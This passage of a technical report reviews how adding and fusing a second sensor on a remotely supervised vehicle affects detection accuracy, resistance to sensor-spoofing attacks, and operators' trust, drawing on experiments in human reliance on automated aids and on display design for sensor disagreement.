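| Hide a real person | Must defeat both sensors | Must defeat only one |
| Create a false person | Must deceive only one | Must deceive both |

Adding a thermal camera under the either-sensor rule therefore makes it harder to hide from the example vehicle but easier to send it false alarms. Under the both-sensor rule, the new camera gives an attacker who wants to hide another sensor to target. With a majority vote among three sensors, an attacker must fool two of them either to hide or to cause a false alarm, provided each sensor needs a different trick. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) shows that this condition can fail. It describes a single object that the tested fused detectors missed in over 90% of trials because its shape affected both sensors at once.

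*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) describes two defences based on the fact that a solid object stops laser pulses from reaching anything behind it. A false vehicle made of injected points often breaks that rule. Checking for this reduced the average success rate of the attack from about 80% to 5.5%, and building the same information into the detector reduced it to 2.3%. An attacker can't easily change the physics behind the check, but one who knows about it will try to work around it, and the figures come from the researchers' own attacks.

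Another defence trains the fused network to detect which source is inconsistent with the others and exclude it. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) reports that this improved object detection under attack by 19.7% to 48.2% over earlier methods, with no loss on clean data. The defence needs at least three sources to work well.

Every sensor also adds a cable, the manufacturer's software and often a network connection, which an intruder could use to attack the system without interfering with the light or radio waves the sensor detects. The team can reduce that risk by accepting only updates digitally signed by the manufacturer and by keeping the sensor from accessing the steering commands.

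An intruder could exploit this fallback. If the example vehicle stops whenever a camera degrades, anyone who can cover a lens can stop it. The vehicle should still stop, but it should immediately send the operator its position and the last clear pictures, so that the operator can treat the stop as a possible intrusion as well as a maintenance problem.

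## How operators' trust responds to better sensing

If the team picks the right sensor, combines its readings well and keeps it clean, the example vehicle will make fewer mistakes, but operators may not trust it much more. In experiments, people often notice that one automated aid is better than another, but their trust usually changes less than the aid's reliability does, and sometimes it doesn't change at all.

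The experiments described in this section changed how often an aid was right, but none added a sensor. They therefore show how people respond to a more reliable machine, and reliability is only part of what a new sensor provides.

### Comparing a good aid with a poor one

Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tested 22 US Army drone operators in the simulator that the Army uses for its Shadow and Gray Eagle drones. In a 60-minute mission, each operator searched a busy civilian area for a wanted person and also tried a new aid that announced the positions of enemy armoured vehicles. The operator had to check each position and report whether a vehicle was there. The aid was right 90% of the time for 11 operators and 70% of the time for the other 11, and its errors were false alarms.

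Afterwards the operators filled in two trust questionnaires, and neither showed a difference between the groups. From earlier experiments, the researchers had expected a gap of about one standard deviation, but the gap was less than 0.2. On two individual questions, however, operators with the better aid agreed more strongly that it analysed problems consistently and that they believed it rather than themselves when uncertain.

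This is weak evidence in either direction. The pandemic cut recruitment from a planned 34 people to 22, and reliably detecting a gap of 0.2 standard deviations would take roughly 400 people in each group. Testing single questions after the full questionnaires have shown nothing also makes chance findings more likely. The most interesting result is that the gap in trust between the good and poor aids was 5.0 points among the most tired operators and 0.4 among the least tired. All of them took part in the evening after duty days of 12 hours or more. Dividing 22 people by aid and three levels of fatigue leaves fewer than four in each group on average, so this is only a hint, but Wilson and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which tired operators also became more sensitive to an aid's failures.

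Ross (2008), in *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, found the expected effect with 140 university volunteers. They watched 120 five-second video clips from a ground robot searching an office building, and reported whether each showed a terrorist, an unconscious civilian, a bomb or an empty room. Twenty worked alone, and the rest had an aid that was 75%, 80%, 85%, 90%, 95% or 99% reliable.

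Trust, rated on a nine-point scale, rose with reliability, but the correlation was only 0.29. Participants rated only the 95% and 99% aids significantly higher than the 75% aid. A team whose new sensor raised an aid's reliability from 75% to 85% could therefore survey 40 operators and see no clear change. The share of clips on which people agreed with the aid followed reliability more closely, with a correlation of 0.66. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of trust, because even people who ignore an aid will agree with it more often when it is more accurate.

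### When an aid gets better or worse

Operators have usually worked with a system before it gets a new sensor, so their trust depends on how well it worked before as well as how well it works now. A laboratory at Dalhousie University in Canada has run several experiments on this. Participants judged whether a picture contained more blue or more orange, with advice from an automated aid whose reliability changed over 300 trials. The aid improved from 50% reliable (no better than chance) to 100% for one group and declined from 100% to 50% for the other.

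Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues ran the original experiment in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (2024). Two follow-ups each analysed data from 80 people recruited online. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (2024), Holland, Perry and Neyedli asked participants to answer before and after seeing the advice, which showed how often the advice changed their minds. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence in Dynamically Reliable Automation* (2025), Holland and Neyedli told participants the right answer after every trial.

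| Experiment | Right answer shown | Trust as the aid improved | Trust as the aid declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rittenberg and colleagues | No | Fell | Started high, then fell |
| Holland and colleagues | No | Stayed level | Stayed level, no different from the other group |
| Holland and Neyedli | Yes | Stayed level | Stayed level, above the other group |

The experiments had different results for what happens to trust when an aid gets worse, but in all of them, an aid that improved from 50% to 100% reliability gained no trust. In the first experiment, trust kept falling even after the aid stopped making mistakes, according to *most people dont trust automation*, a Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab blog post about the work. The post suggests that people who learn early that advice is poor stop checking it, and without feedback they cannot discover that it has improved. Feedback alone does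 not seem to solve this, since trust stayed level in the experiment that provided it.

The starting point matters. In another experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues, the aid improved from 70% to 100%, and trust did rise.

People's behavior followed the aid's reliability more closely than their ratings did. In both follow-ups, participants' final answers were more accurate when the aid was better. This shows that they used the advice, but not that they used it more as it improved. Suppose someone is right 70% of the time alone and switches to the aid's answer in 40% of disagreements. At that same switching rate, they would be right 62% of the time with a 50% accurate aid and 82% with a perfect one. Holland and colleagues measured switching directly and found that it rose by about 2 percentage points per block of 50 trials in the improving group and fell by about 3 in the declining group.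 Neither trend was significant by itself, but the difference between them was.

A team that adds a thermal camera after operators have spent a winter with a poor detector may face the same problem as the aid that began at 50%. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that people should start using automation only when it is reliable enough, which is too late for these operators. But the experiments may exaggerate the difficulty. Participants in the 2024 follow-up heard only that the aid was not always accurate, whereas the operators know that engineers have fitted a new camera. Judging coloured squares for a few dollars is also very different from watching for people on a track. Early failures are not always worse than late ones, either. *How Can I Trust You?* compared the two during a drive and found that trust fell by about 31% after early automation failures and 35% after late ones, which is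 not a significant difference.

To avoid giving operators a second bad start, the team can run the thermal camera silently, as it did when choosing the sensor, until it has tuned the software. It can then present the vehicle as a changed system and show operators how many volunteers it found in the dark before and after the change. The team should also record what operators do, such as how many reports they open, because their behaviour could change even if a survey showed no change in trust.

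### Misses, false alarms and the choice of rule

An average reliability figure doesn't show whether an aid's errors are misses or false alarms, and operators react differently to the two. Compliance means acting when an alarm system raises an alarm, and reliance means taking no action while it is silent. In a model by Meyer, false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance. An operator who has opened many pictures of fence posts after false alarms stops hurrying to open the next one, while an operator who knows the vehicle misses people keeps watching the video.

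*Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks*, a chapter from the US Army Research Laboratory, reviews the evidence. A 2006 experiment by Dixon and Wickens supported Meyer's model and found the two effects largely separate. Other work showed that misses can also harm an operator's other tasks by drawing attention to the raw pictures. But in 2007, Dixon and colleagues found that false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses reduced only reliance. The researchers suggested that false alarms had lowered trust in the whole system.

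The chapter suggests that differences between people, such as how well they switch attention, might explain the conflicting results. Trust does develop differently from person to person, and *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) used such characteristics to predict which pattern a person's trust would follow, with 70% accuracy.

In Ross's main experiment, which had 329 participants, false alarms also did more damage than misses. People agreed with the aid's next correct recommendation 95% of the time after a miss, but only 80% of the time after a false alarm. Ross noted that earlier research had usually found the opposite. Some clips were hard to make out, so participants may not have noticed all the misses. The more obvious an error was, the less often people agreed with the aid afterwards.

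False alarms probably matter even more in the field, because operators see them but rarely learn of misses. Operators may also count some correct reports as errors, such as when the radar detects a person hidden behind leaves.

Laboratory studies may understate the problem because targets are common in them. In Ross's single-aid experiment, 36 of the 120 clips contained something to report. The least accurate aid, at 75%, missed 15 of these and raised 15 false alarms, so 21 of its 36 alarms (58%) were correct. On the example vehicle, where one object in 100 is a person, only 16% of alarms are correct even with a 95% accurate detector.

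The same difference makes a popular rule of thumb risky. The Army chapter quotes a review by Wickens and Dixon which found that an aid less than about 70% reliable was worse than none, and *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* puts the threshold at 70–75%. The example detector is well above this threshold if reliability means the share of all objects it classifies correctly, but far below it if reliability means the share of alarms that are right, which is what the operator experiences.

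Operators' reactions therefore affect the choice between reporting a person when either camera raises an alarm and waiting for both. In the earlier calculation, which assumed independent errors, the either-sensor rule found almost all of the 100 people but raised 1,065 alarms, about nine in ten of them false. The both-sensor rule found 90 people with 115 alarms. If operators open every alarm under the both-sensor rule but skip one in ten under the either-sensor rule, they find about the same number of people with each. Skipping one in ten seems a low estimate when about nine in ten alarms turn out to be things like posts and sheep.

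Knocton, in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Target Recognition System*, describes a similar trade-off in underwater mine detection. Designers usually set the software to avoid missing a mine, which causes many false alarms, and these tend to reduce operators' trust and reliance.

The both-sensor rule has a less visible danger. Its alarms are usually right, so operators have good reason to act on them. But the vehicle now misses almost twice as many people as it did with one camera. If false alarms can reduce reliance as well as compliance, a lack of them could plausibly raise both, and operators would then depend more on the vehicle's silence just as that silence had become less trustworthy. The team should give operators the two figures separately: about eight in ten alarms are right, and one person in ten passes without an alarm. (With correlated errors, the first figure would be lower.)

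### A poor aid beside good ones

Some vehicles keep their sensors' alarms separate, so the operator sees what each sensor detected. The operator then has to judge several sensors, and a poor one may damage trust in the others.

Keller and Rice (2010) compared whether people judge each aid by its own record (component-specific trust) or treat the aids as a single unit, so that one bad aid lowers trust in all of them (system-wide trust). Participants watched two gauges for faults while flying a simulated drone, and each gauge had an aid that was 100%, 85% or 75% reliable. The results supported system-wide trust, according to a summary in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016). However, the sample was small, and with only two gauges the bad aid made up half the system.

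Rice and Geels (2010) used four gauges, three of them with perfect aids and one with an aid that missed faults but raised no false alarms. Operators still treated the aids as a single system when deciding how much to trust them. Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark (2013) found the same effect with eight gauges, where one aid was 70% reliable and the other seven were perfect. *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (2013), a conference paper on an eight-gauge experiment with the same design, reports that both misses and false alarms reduced trust in the perfect aids. False alarms reduced it more, in both compliance and reliance.

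Rice and colleagues then tried to find out who is most prone to this. They asked 94 people to imagine a flight and, in a second survey, 120 people to imagine a trip in a rental car. Some read a version with a fault, in which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake or the low-fuel light came on with an almost full tank. They trusted the failed device less than people who read the version without the fault, and they also trusted unrelated devices less, such as the landing gear or the antilock brakes. People who generally felt more negative about automation failures lost more trust. Age, gender, income and familiarity with automated devices did not predict the loss.

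These surveys measured opinions about imaginary trips. Distrust that spreads is also sometimes justified. A faulty warning light is some evidence that the rental company neglects its cars, so it is a reason to worry about the brakes. In the gauge experiments, the other aids were perfect, so distrusting them could only do harm. On the example vehicle, the same mud can cover both cameras, so a failure in one is a good reason to check the other. But seeing the thermal camera raise false alarms over sun-warmed rocks all afternoon does not give an operator a good reason to doubt the day camera's alarms.

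Ross's main experiment had more encouraging results. Participants watched two video feeds at once for 60 clips each, and each feed had its own aid. Some had two aids that were 95% reliable, some had two that were 75% reliable, and some had one of each. Participants did not know how reliable the aids were.

| Reliability of the aid | Reliability of the aid beside it | Trust, out of 9 | Clips on which people agreed with the aid |
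|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 7.1 | 85% |
| 95% | 75% | 6.8 | 83% |
| 75% | 95% | 6.0 | 77% |
| 75% | 75% | 5.6 | 77% |

People who had one good aid and one bad aid trusted the good one more and agreed with it more, so they could tell the two apart. Having the bad aid alongside lowered agreement with the good one by only about two percentage points, and the drop in trust in the good one was not significant. Having the good aid alongside slightly raised trust in the bad one, which is the opposite of the usual worry but still an error.

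The participants distinguished between the aids less than they should have. Someone who identified every clip correctly would have agreed with the 95% reliable aid on 95% of clips and with the 75% reliable aid on 75%. The participants agreed on 83% and 77%, partly because they made mistakes of their own while watching two feeds. In Lee and See's terms, this is poor resolution, since a 20-point difference in reliability produced a 6-point difference in agreement.

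Ross also varied what participants believed the aids to be: two human teammates, two identical robots, or two robots of different types. People were expected to judge different-looking robots more separately than identical ones. When one robot in a pair was better than the other, people rated it significantly higher if the two were identical (6.6 against 5.6), but not if they were of different types (6.6 against 6.2). Each group had only about 33 people, so the comparison between them is shaky, but it doesn't support the idea that operators will judge a thermal camera and a radar separately just because they look different.

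An aid's purpose may matter more than its appearance. In *The effectiveness of system-wide trust repair strategies* (Atchley, 2023), participants supervised three automated tasks that differed in appearance and function. When the aid for a task involving animals became less reliable, participants lost trust only in that aid. Attempts to repair that trust failed. Atchley warns that coding errors in another task, which used dials, compromised the findings.

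If that pattern holds, distrust should spread most between aids that do the same job, like the gauge aids. For example, if a day camera and a thermal camera both look for people, an operator who stops trusting one may well discount the other, but would probably trust the vehicle's satellite positioning as much as before. This is a guess from a few experiments, and distrust spread little between Ross's two aids, even though they also did the same job.

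### Fighter pilots and a fused confidence score

The experiment most like a remote operator's work took place in an F-16 simulator. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, tested 14 military pilots, who averaged about 1,600 flight hours, and 14 people with little or no flying experience. Each participant directed four uncrewed aircraft from a tablet in the cockpit, on missions to find and destroy air defences. Each mission had five possible targets, some of them decoys.

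For each possible target, the tablet showed a score from 0 to 100% that was supposed to combine the four aircraft's sensor data. A score above 80% was a recommendation to attack. Participants could also open the individual aircraft's readings to check the score. After every decision, they saw a message showing whether the target had been real. They rated their trust from 1 to 5 as often as they liked, with a reminder after 45 seconds.

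Each participant flew four missions of up to 15 minutes. The recommendations were good throughout one mission and poor throughout another. In a third, the first three recommendations were good and the last two poor, and in the fourth this order was reversed. Average trust was 3.82 in the two missions that began well and 2.37 in the two that began badly, a large and statistically clear difference. Participants also followed the recommendations more often and identified more targets correctly in the missions that began well.

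Average trust over a whole mission did not differ significantly between the mission that stayed good and the one that turned bad, or between the one that stayed bad and the one that improved. Scielzo and Lin conclude that accuracy at the beginning of a mission anchors trust. If so, an operator might go on trusting a vehicle whose thermal camera ices over halfway through a patrol. But if trust fell only after the last two of five recommendations, averaging would hide much of the fall, so the experiment is weak evidence that trust did not change.

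Trust also seemed to reset with each new mission in the study, which suggests that a clear break could give a retrofitted system a fresh start. In the colour experiments, by contrast, trust never recovered, but participants had no such break. Scielzo and Lin think trust may have reset because the system was unpredictable, and that a consistently good or bad system might affect trust for longer. Their employer, which sells military training, funded the study, and a main aim was to validate their own method of measuring trust.

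Trust followed accuracy far more clearly in this study than among the Army's drone operators. Each participant saw both good and poor recommendations, so they could compare the two, and they learned the correct answer after every decision. Most operators of a real vehicle work with one version of it and rarely find out whether it was right when it gave no alert, so the Army experiment may be the better guide to what they would say in a survey.

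### Testing an actual second sensor

The score in the F-16 study represented combined sensor data, but the experimenters set its accuracy themselves. They never varied the number or type of sensors or the method of combining them. The study shows how people respond to a fused score that is right or wrong, but not whether they would have trusted the same score more if it had come from a radar and a camera instead of a camera alone.

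The team could separate the two effects by dividing its operators into three groups and showing them recordings from the staged runs. The first group would see only the day camera's pictures and get alarms based on that camera alone. The second would see the same pictures but get the more accurate alarms calculated from both cameras. The third would get those improved alarms and see both cameras' pictures. Any difference between the first two groups would come from the more reliable alarms, and any difference between the second and third would come from the extra picture.

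The recordings should include noon, dusk and an hour in which the thermal camera fails, because overall trust could rise in the third group while its operators still trusted the vehicle too much after the failure. The second group may be the most interesting, because at night its operators would receive correct reports of people but the pictures they opened would be almost black. They might then trust their alarms less than the first group did, even though their alarms were better.

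## Showing the operator where the sensors agree and disagree

The vehicle could send operators the new camera's evidence as a second picture. It could also send a single answer that combines both cameras, add the software's confidence score, or interrupt the operator only when the cameras disagree.

Suppose the vehicle is driving at dusk, and the thermal camera detects a person 40 metres ahead but the day camera detects nobody. As in the earlier examples, one object in 100 is a person, the thermal camera detects 95% of people, the day camera detects 40% at dusk, and each raises a false alarm on 5% of other objects. If the cameras' errors are independent, then among 10,000 objects the thermal camera will detect 57 people that the day camera misses and raise 470 false alarms that the day camera does not. When only the thermal camera reports a person, it is therefore right about one time in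 nine.

At midday, when both detectors find 95% of people, a person is actually there in only one in 100 cases of the same disagreement. In good light, the day camera's failure to detect anyone is strong evidence that no one is there, but at dusk it is weak evidence. An operator who knows only that the cameras disagree can't tell how much weight to give the day camera's result.

### Four displays for the same moment

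| Display | What appears at dusk | What the operator can check | Rough time per report | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fused answer | "Person, 40 m", or nothing if both cameras must agree | Nothing, without driving closer | 1–2 seconds | Hides the disagreement |
| Answer with a confidence figure | "Person, 40 m, 11%" | Whether reports with that figure have usually been right | 2–3 seconds | A wrong figure looks as exact as a right one |
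| Both cameras' views | A bright upright shape beside an almost black picture | Shape, movement, and whether the day picture is usable | 5–10 seconds | The black picture looks like a vote against the thermal camera |
| Alert only on conflict | "Cameras disagree", with both pictures | The same as with both views | 5–10 seconds, plus the interruption | Silence looks like safety even when both cameras are blind |

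The times are guesses that the team should replace with measurements.

The rule for combining the sensors determines what the fused answer leaves out. If the vehicle reports a person only when both cameras detect one, the screen doesn't show those 57 people and looks the same as it would on an empty track.

The 11% figure is correct in this example, but it can lead to a bad decision. An operator who skips every report below 50% would skip 57 of the 95 people the thermal camera finds. These reports are worth opening if finding one person justifies checking about eight false alarms, and the operator needs to know that as well as the percentage.

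With both views, the operator can add knowledge the software lacks, such as that a large rock at that bend holds the afternoon's heat. The main risk is that the almost black day picture misleads the operator. A "no person" label beside it treats the camera's inability to see as evidence that nobody is there, so the label should have a third state, such as "too dark to judge", which the vehicle's degradation detection can supply. This may also help the operator keep trusting the day camera at noon, since distrust tends to spread from one aid to others. The thermal picture can mislead too, because people tend to believe a sharp image.

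Alerts on conflict work best when conflicts are rare. In an hour of driving at dusk, the vehicle passes about 1,080 objects and the cameras disagree on about 108 of them, six of which are people. At 10 seconds each, checking them would take 18 minutes. The cameras would also agree on about seven detections, nearly three of them false, and the operator would get no alert to check those. (The vehicle can settle some conflicts itself by tracking the object until it is closer.)

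### When a confidence figure is too high

A confidence figure is useful only if it matches observed accuracy, so that about 80 of every 100 reports marked 80% turn out to be right. A detector's score doesn't automatically match accuracy in this way. Designers can use the score to rank detections from weak to strong, but to use it as a confidence figure, somebody has to count how often detections with a given score are correct.

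The team can do this with its staged runs by grouping the reports by the figure on the screen and counting how many in each group were people. If 200 reports showed about 80% and only 70 were people, the software should have shown 35%. The team can then replace the raw figure with the observed share, and repeat the count separately for noon, dusk and fog.

Fusion often produces probabilities that are too high because it counts shared evidence twice. In the earlier example, the software might multiply the odds that an object is a person by 19 (95% divided by 5%) for each alarm, which gives the 78% figure for a confirmed alarm. Multiplying a second time is valid only if the second camera's false alarms are unrelated to the first's. If their correlation is 0.3, the correct figure is 35%.

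A wrong base rate has a similar effect. Software tuned on recordings from a busy depot, where one object in 10 was a person, would show 98% for a confirmed alarm. If the sensors' errors were independent, the correct figure would be 78% on the example track and 27% on a forest road where one object in 1,000 is a person. If the false alarms on the track were also correlated at 0.3, the operator would see 98% for alarms that are correct about a third of the time.

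The figure can also be too low. If the software gave the day camera's lack of a detection the same weight at dusk as at noon, it would show 1% instead of 11% for the report in the example.

### Telling operators how often an aid is right

*Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) compared three ways of describing the same detector's accuracy. The 60 participants, all university students, used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target while looking for people in pictures from simulated drones. They could see only one task's display at a time, and each switch took half a second. A detector called out "Danger" when it found a person, and participants could follow it blindly or switch to the pictures and check.

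Each participant did 50 ten-second trials with a detector that was right 74% of the time and 50 with one that was right 90% of the time. One group learned each detector's overall accuracy. A second learned the predictive values (the share of alarms that are right and the share of silences that are right). The third learned the hit rate (the share of threats that trigger an alarm) and the correct-rejection rate (the share of harmless cases that don't).

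| What participants learned | Reliance, 74% detector | Reliance, 90% detector | Score out of 15, 74% detector | Score out of 15, 90% detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive values | 84% | 91% | 11.0 | 12.2 |
| Overall share right | 47% | 80% | 10.6 | 12.2 |
| Hit and correct-rejection rates | 38% | 60% | 9.9 | 11.4 |

Reliance here is the share of silences after which the participant neither reported a threat nor checked the pictures. Silences were correct 92% of the time with the poorer detector and 97% with the better one, so most checks after a silence were unnecessary. Du and colleagues conclude that predictive values and the overall figure both led to more appropriate reliance than hit rates did, but their tests fully support this only for the predictive values. Showing the overall figure led to significantly better tracking and total scores than showing hit rates, but the reported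 tests found no significant advantage for reliance.

Hit rates are hard to use because the operator has to combine them with the base rate, which participants in this experiment didn't know. The paper illustrates this with an airport scanner that has the same error rates and base rate as the example detector, so only 16% of its alarms are correct.

The three groups did not differ significantly in how much they said they trusted the detector, how often they followed its alarms blindly, or how accurately they detected threats. The predictive values did change where people looked, which a trust survey alone would not have shown.

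How many of a detector's silences an operator should check depends on how the effort of checking compares with the harm of a miss. Du and colleagues instead treat reliance as ideal when it equals the predictive value, so an operator whose detector is right in 92% of silences should check the other 8%. But nobody knows in advance which silences those are, and checking 8% at random would catch only about 8% of the misses.

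The example vehicle also encounters people much less often than the experiment presented threats, which appeared in 30% of trials. When both cameras must agree to raise an alarm, 99.9% of silences are correct, but showing operators only that figure would hide the fact that the vehicle misses one person in ten. Operators should see the miss rate as a count, since earlier research cited in the paper found that people reason better with counts than with percentages. A card in the control room could read, "Out of 115 alarms, 90 are people. For every 90 people reported, 10 pass without an alarm." The team should replace these figures with counts from the staged runs.

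Other experiments give mixed support for disclosure. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) studied an aid for telling friendly soldiers from enemies. The aid was always right when it identified someone as friendly, but "unknown" could mean a friend, an enemy or a neutral person. Half the participants learned the predictive value of the "unknown" answer, which had a positive effect on their trust and reliance, according to Du and colleagues' review. A follow-up by Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) compared ways of displaying the same information. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately when the display integrated the likelihood with the other information instead of separating them, and when it used a random mesh instead of a pie chart.

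In a 2017 sonar experiment by Fletcher and colleagues, rings showing how likely a target was did not help people tell targets from noise. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) told participants how often an automated monitor caught faults (its hit rate) and found no sign of a benefit.

### Showing uncertainty for each target

Besides a general figure for the system's past record, a display can show uncertainty about the object in front of the operator. Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, tested this with US soldiers in virtual reality. A simulated soldier in friendly, enemy or blended camouflage walked towards the participant from 50 or 75 metres away. The participant had to decide which side the soldier was on while also watching nearby windows for a civilian.

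In one condition, the aid only drew a box around the target. In the other two, it also showed its estimate of how likely the target was to be an enemy, either as a partly filled bar or as a row of ten dots. The estimate changed ten times a second and became more accurate as the target approached.

The analysis covers 29 of the 36 soldiers who took part. Neither version of the estimate clearly reduced errors overall. For distant targets in an unblended pattern, 18% of participants' "enemy" decisions were wrong with the box alone, 33% with the dots and 39% with the bar. Between 37% and 39% of their "friendly" decisions were wrong in each of the three conditions.

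These numbers are uncertain because Gardony and colleagues did not directly test the rise from 18%, and the range printed for the 39% figure is 1% to 22%, which cannot be right because it excludes 39%. They think the soldiers trusted the estimate more when a target was hard to see, and that this trust overrode their trained reluctance to call someone an enemy. If so, the soldiers relied on the aid most when the target was far away and the estimate was least accurate. The operator at dusk is in a similar position, because the day camera's picture is black and there is nothing else to check the thermal camera's report against.

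The experiment's code added a delay of about a second to responses to distant targets, so the experiment provides no usable evidence on whether the estimates slowed people down.

In *Uncertainty on Display*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2025) showed confidence figures to pedestrians instead of operators. In virtual reality, 26 people crossed a street at night in front of a driverless car. In some trials, a screen on the car read "Pedestrian Detected" with a figure of 90% or 20%. In others, the car conveyed high or low confidence by how unevenly it braked. Participants trusted the car less and felt less safe when its confidence was low.

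The car stopped every time, and the percentages did not come from a real detector. Showing 20% on a car that always stops gives people a reason for distrust that its behaviour doesn't justify. Four participants thought the number was the battery level, and one said that even 95% would feel insecure. Luo and colleagues found that participants trusted the car more with the screen than with uneven braking, but every condition included a confidence cue, so the experiment doesn't show that adding a figure raises trust.

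### More information without more trust

Two experiments with robots varied how much the display showed. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026), 25 people steered a robot arm that guessed which object they wanted and helped them reach it. The robot either didn't reveal its guess, showed it on a screen, or spoke it aloud. Some versions gave only the top guess, and others gave several candidates with confidence scores.

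Every version with feedback made the robot's guess match the person's goal more often and change fewer times. Trust rose significantly in only one of eight comparisons with the silent robot, when the screen showed just the top guess in a cluttered sorting task (5.5 against 4.6 out of 7). Adding scores brought no consistent gain. About half the participants preferred a version with scores in a simple shelving task, but only 24% did in the cluttered one, where one participant reported ignoring the numbers. The experiment concerned a robot's guesses about people's intentions, so it applies only indirectly to sensor displays.

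*Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) is closer to the example. Forty-five students monitored a simulated ground vehicle travelling with soldiers. One group saw only the vehicle's current status. A second also saw zones that could help or hinder it, such as areas of rough ground or jammed communications. The third saw all this plus a projection of the vehicle's future status and a marking for uncertain information.

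On one of three trust questionnaires, the second group's average rose from 57 to 61 during the experiment, while the third group's fell from 61 to 60. Average workload ratings were 38, 37 and 41 out of 100 and did not differ significantly. With only 15 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on either measure.

Checking extra views takes time away from the operator's other tasks. In Du and colleagues' experiment, the group that learned hit rates checked the pictures most often after a silence and had the worst tracking scores. Each check took them away from the joystick, and the half-second switch added to the delay. Operators of the example vehicle would have less time to watch the live video or supervise a second vehicle.

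### When a second view contradicts the first

*Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Andersson and Othman, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, examined disagreement between views. Thirty-three people supervised a simulated ground vehicle on a delivery route while a drone flew about 10 seconds ahead. The screen showed the vehicle's view, a smaller drone view and a map. The vehicle stopped before a narrow passage and prompted the participant to let it continue or take over. At that point the drone view showed a photograph taken earlier, when the drone passed.

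In half of the analysed trials, both views showed a clear passage. In the other half, the drone's photograph showed a truck or fallen logs in the way, but the vehicle's own view was clear. Participants took over in 31.8% of the conflicting trials and 7.6% of the others. They rated the system's reliability at 2.9 out of 7 after a conflict and 6.4 when the views agreed.

The passage was clear every time, so none of these interventions was necessary. Intervening also had no drawback for participants, because the video ended as soon as they chose. A person who can't tell which view is right may sensibly take control. The roughly two-thirds who let the vehicle continue were right in these trials, but they would have been wrong if the vehicle's view had been the faulty one. The analysed trials include no such case, so they show that conflict between the views makes people more cautious, but not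 whether people can work out which source to believe.

Decisions took 3.6 seconds on average, and conflict did not lengthen them significantly. However, in most of the videos the drone's photograph mistakenly appeared four to seven seconds before the request, so participants could start deciding before timing began.

Only three participants wrote that they would have preferred a system without the drone view, although it was wrong in half of the analysed trials. Many valued the view for planning ahead, but several could not tell how old the photograph was, and two thought the drone was following the vehicle. Andersson and Othman recommend displaying the time difference between the two views. Their recommendation also applies to the example vehicle if it keeps the last clear day picture on the screen after fog closes in. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 14 metres in 10 seconds,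 so an old picture with no time shown can make a correct thermal report look false.

A reasonable first design for the example vehicle is a short line giving each camera's result, such as "Thermal: person. Day: too dark to judge", with the count of how often such reports are right and both pictures available on request. The team has to test whether this works better than the plain fused answer.

### Judging a display by operators' decisions

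A good display leads operators to accept the system's correct outputs and reject its wrong ones. The team can test this with recordings from the staged runs, because the team knows who was there.

1. Select reports from noon, dusk, fog and a period with a failed camera, including cases where each camera is the one that is wrong.
2. Have every operator judge reports with both displays, using different recordings for each and varying which display comes first.
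3. Record whether the operator accepts or rejects each report, how long it takes, and how much the operator trusts the system at the end.
4. Calculate the share of correct reports accepted and the share of wrong reports rejected, separately for each condition.
5. Repeat the exercise with stretches in which the vehicle reported nothing, to see whether operators look at the video when it has missed someone.

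Suppose the team compares a display that shows the fused answer alone with one that adds a sharp thermal picture. Each operator judges 100 correct and 100 wrong reports with each display. The averages, which are invented, are as follows.

| Measure | Fused answer | Fused answer with thermal picture |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust, out of 7 | 4.3 | 5.2 |
| Correct reports accepted, out of 100 | 84 | 85 |
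| Wrong reports rejected, out of 100 | 70 | 52 |
| Right decisions, out of 200 | 154 | 137 |
| Average time per report | 2 seconds | 7 seconds |

With the new display, operators' trust rose by almost a point. They were barely more likely to accept correct reports but much more likely to accept wrong ones, perhaps because warm rocks look convincing in a sharp picture. Someone relying only on a trust survey would have recommended the display.

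A simple check is to subtract the share of wrong reports that operators accept from the share of correct reports they accept. The plain answer scores 84 − 30 = 54, and the version with the picture scores 85 − 48 = 37. Someone who accepts everything or rejects everything scores zero, so a display can't raise this score just by making people more trusting or more suspicious.

The team then has to adjust for how often reports are wrong in the field. At dusk, reports from the thermal camera alone include about eight false ones for each real person. For every 100 real people in such reports, the new display would lead operators to follow up one more of them and about 150 more false alarms. The test should also include some sessions with this mix, because an operator who has just seen eight false reports in a row may judge the ninth differently from one who expects half to be real.
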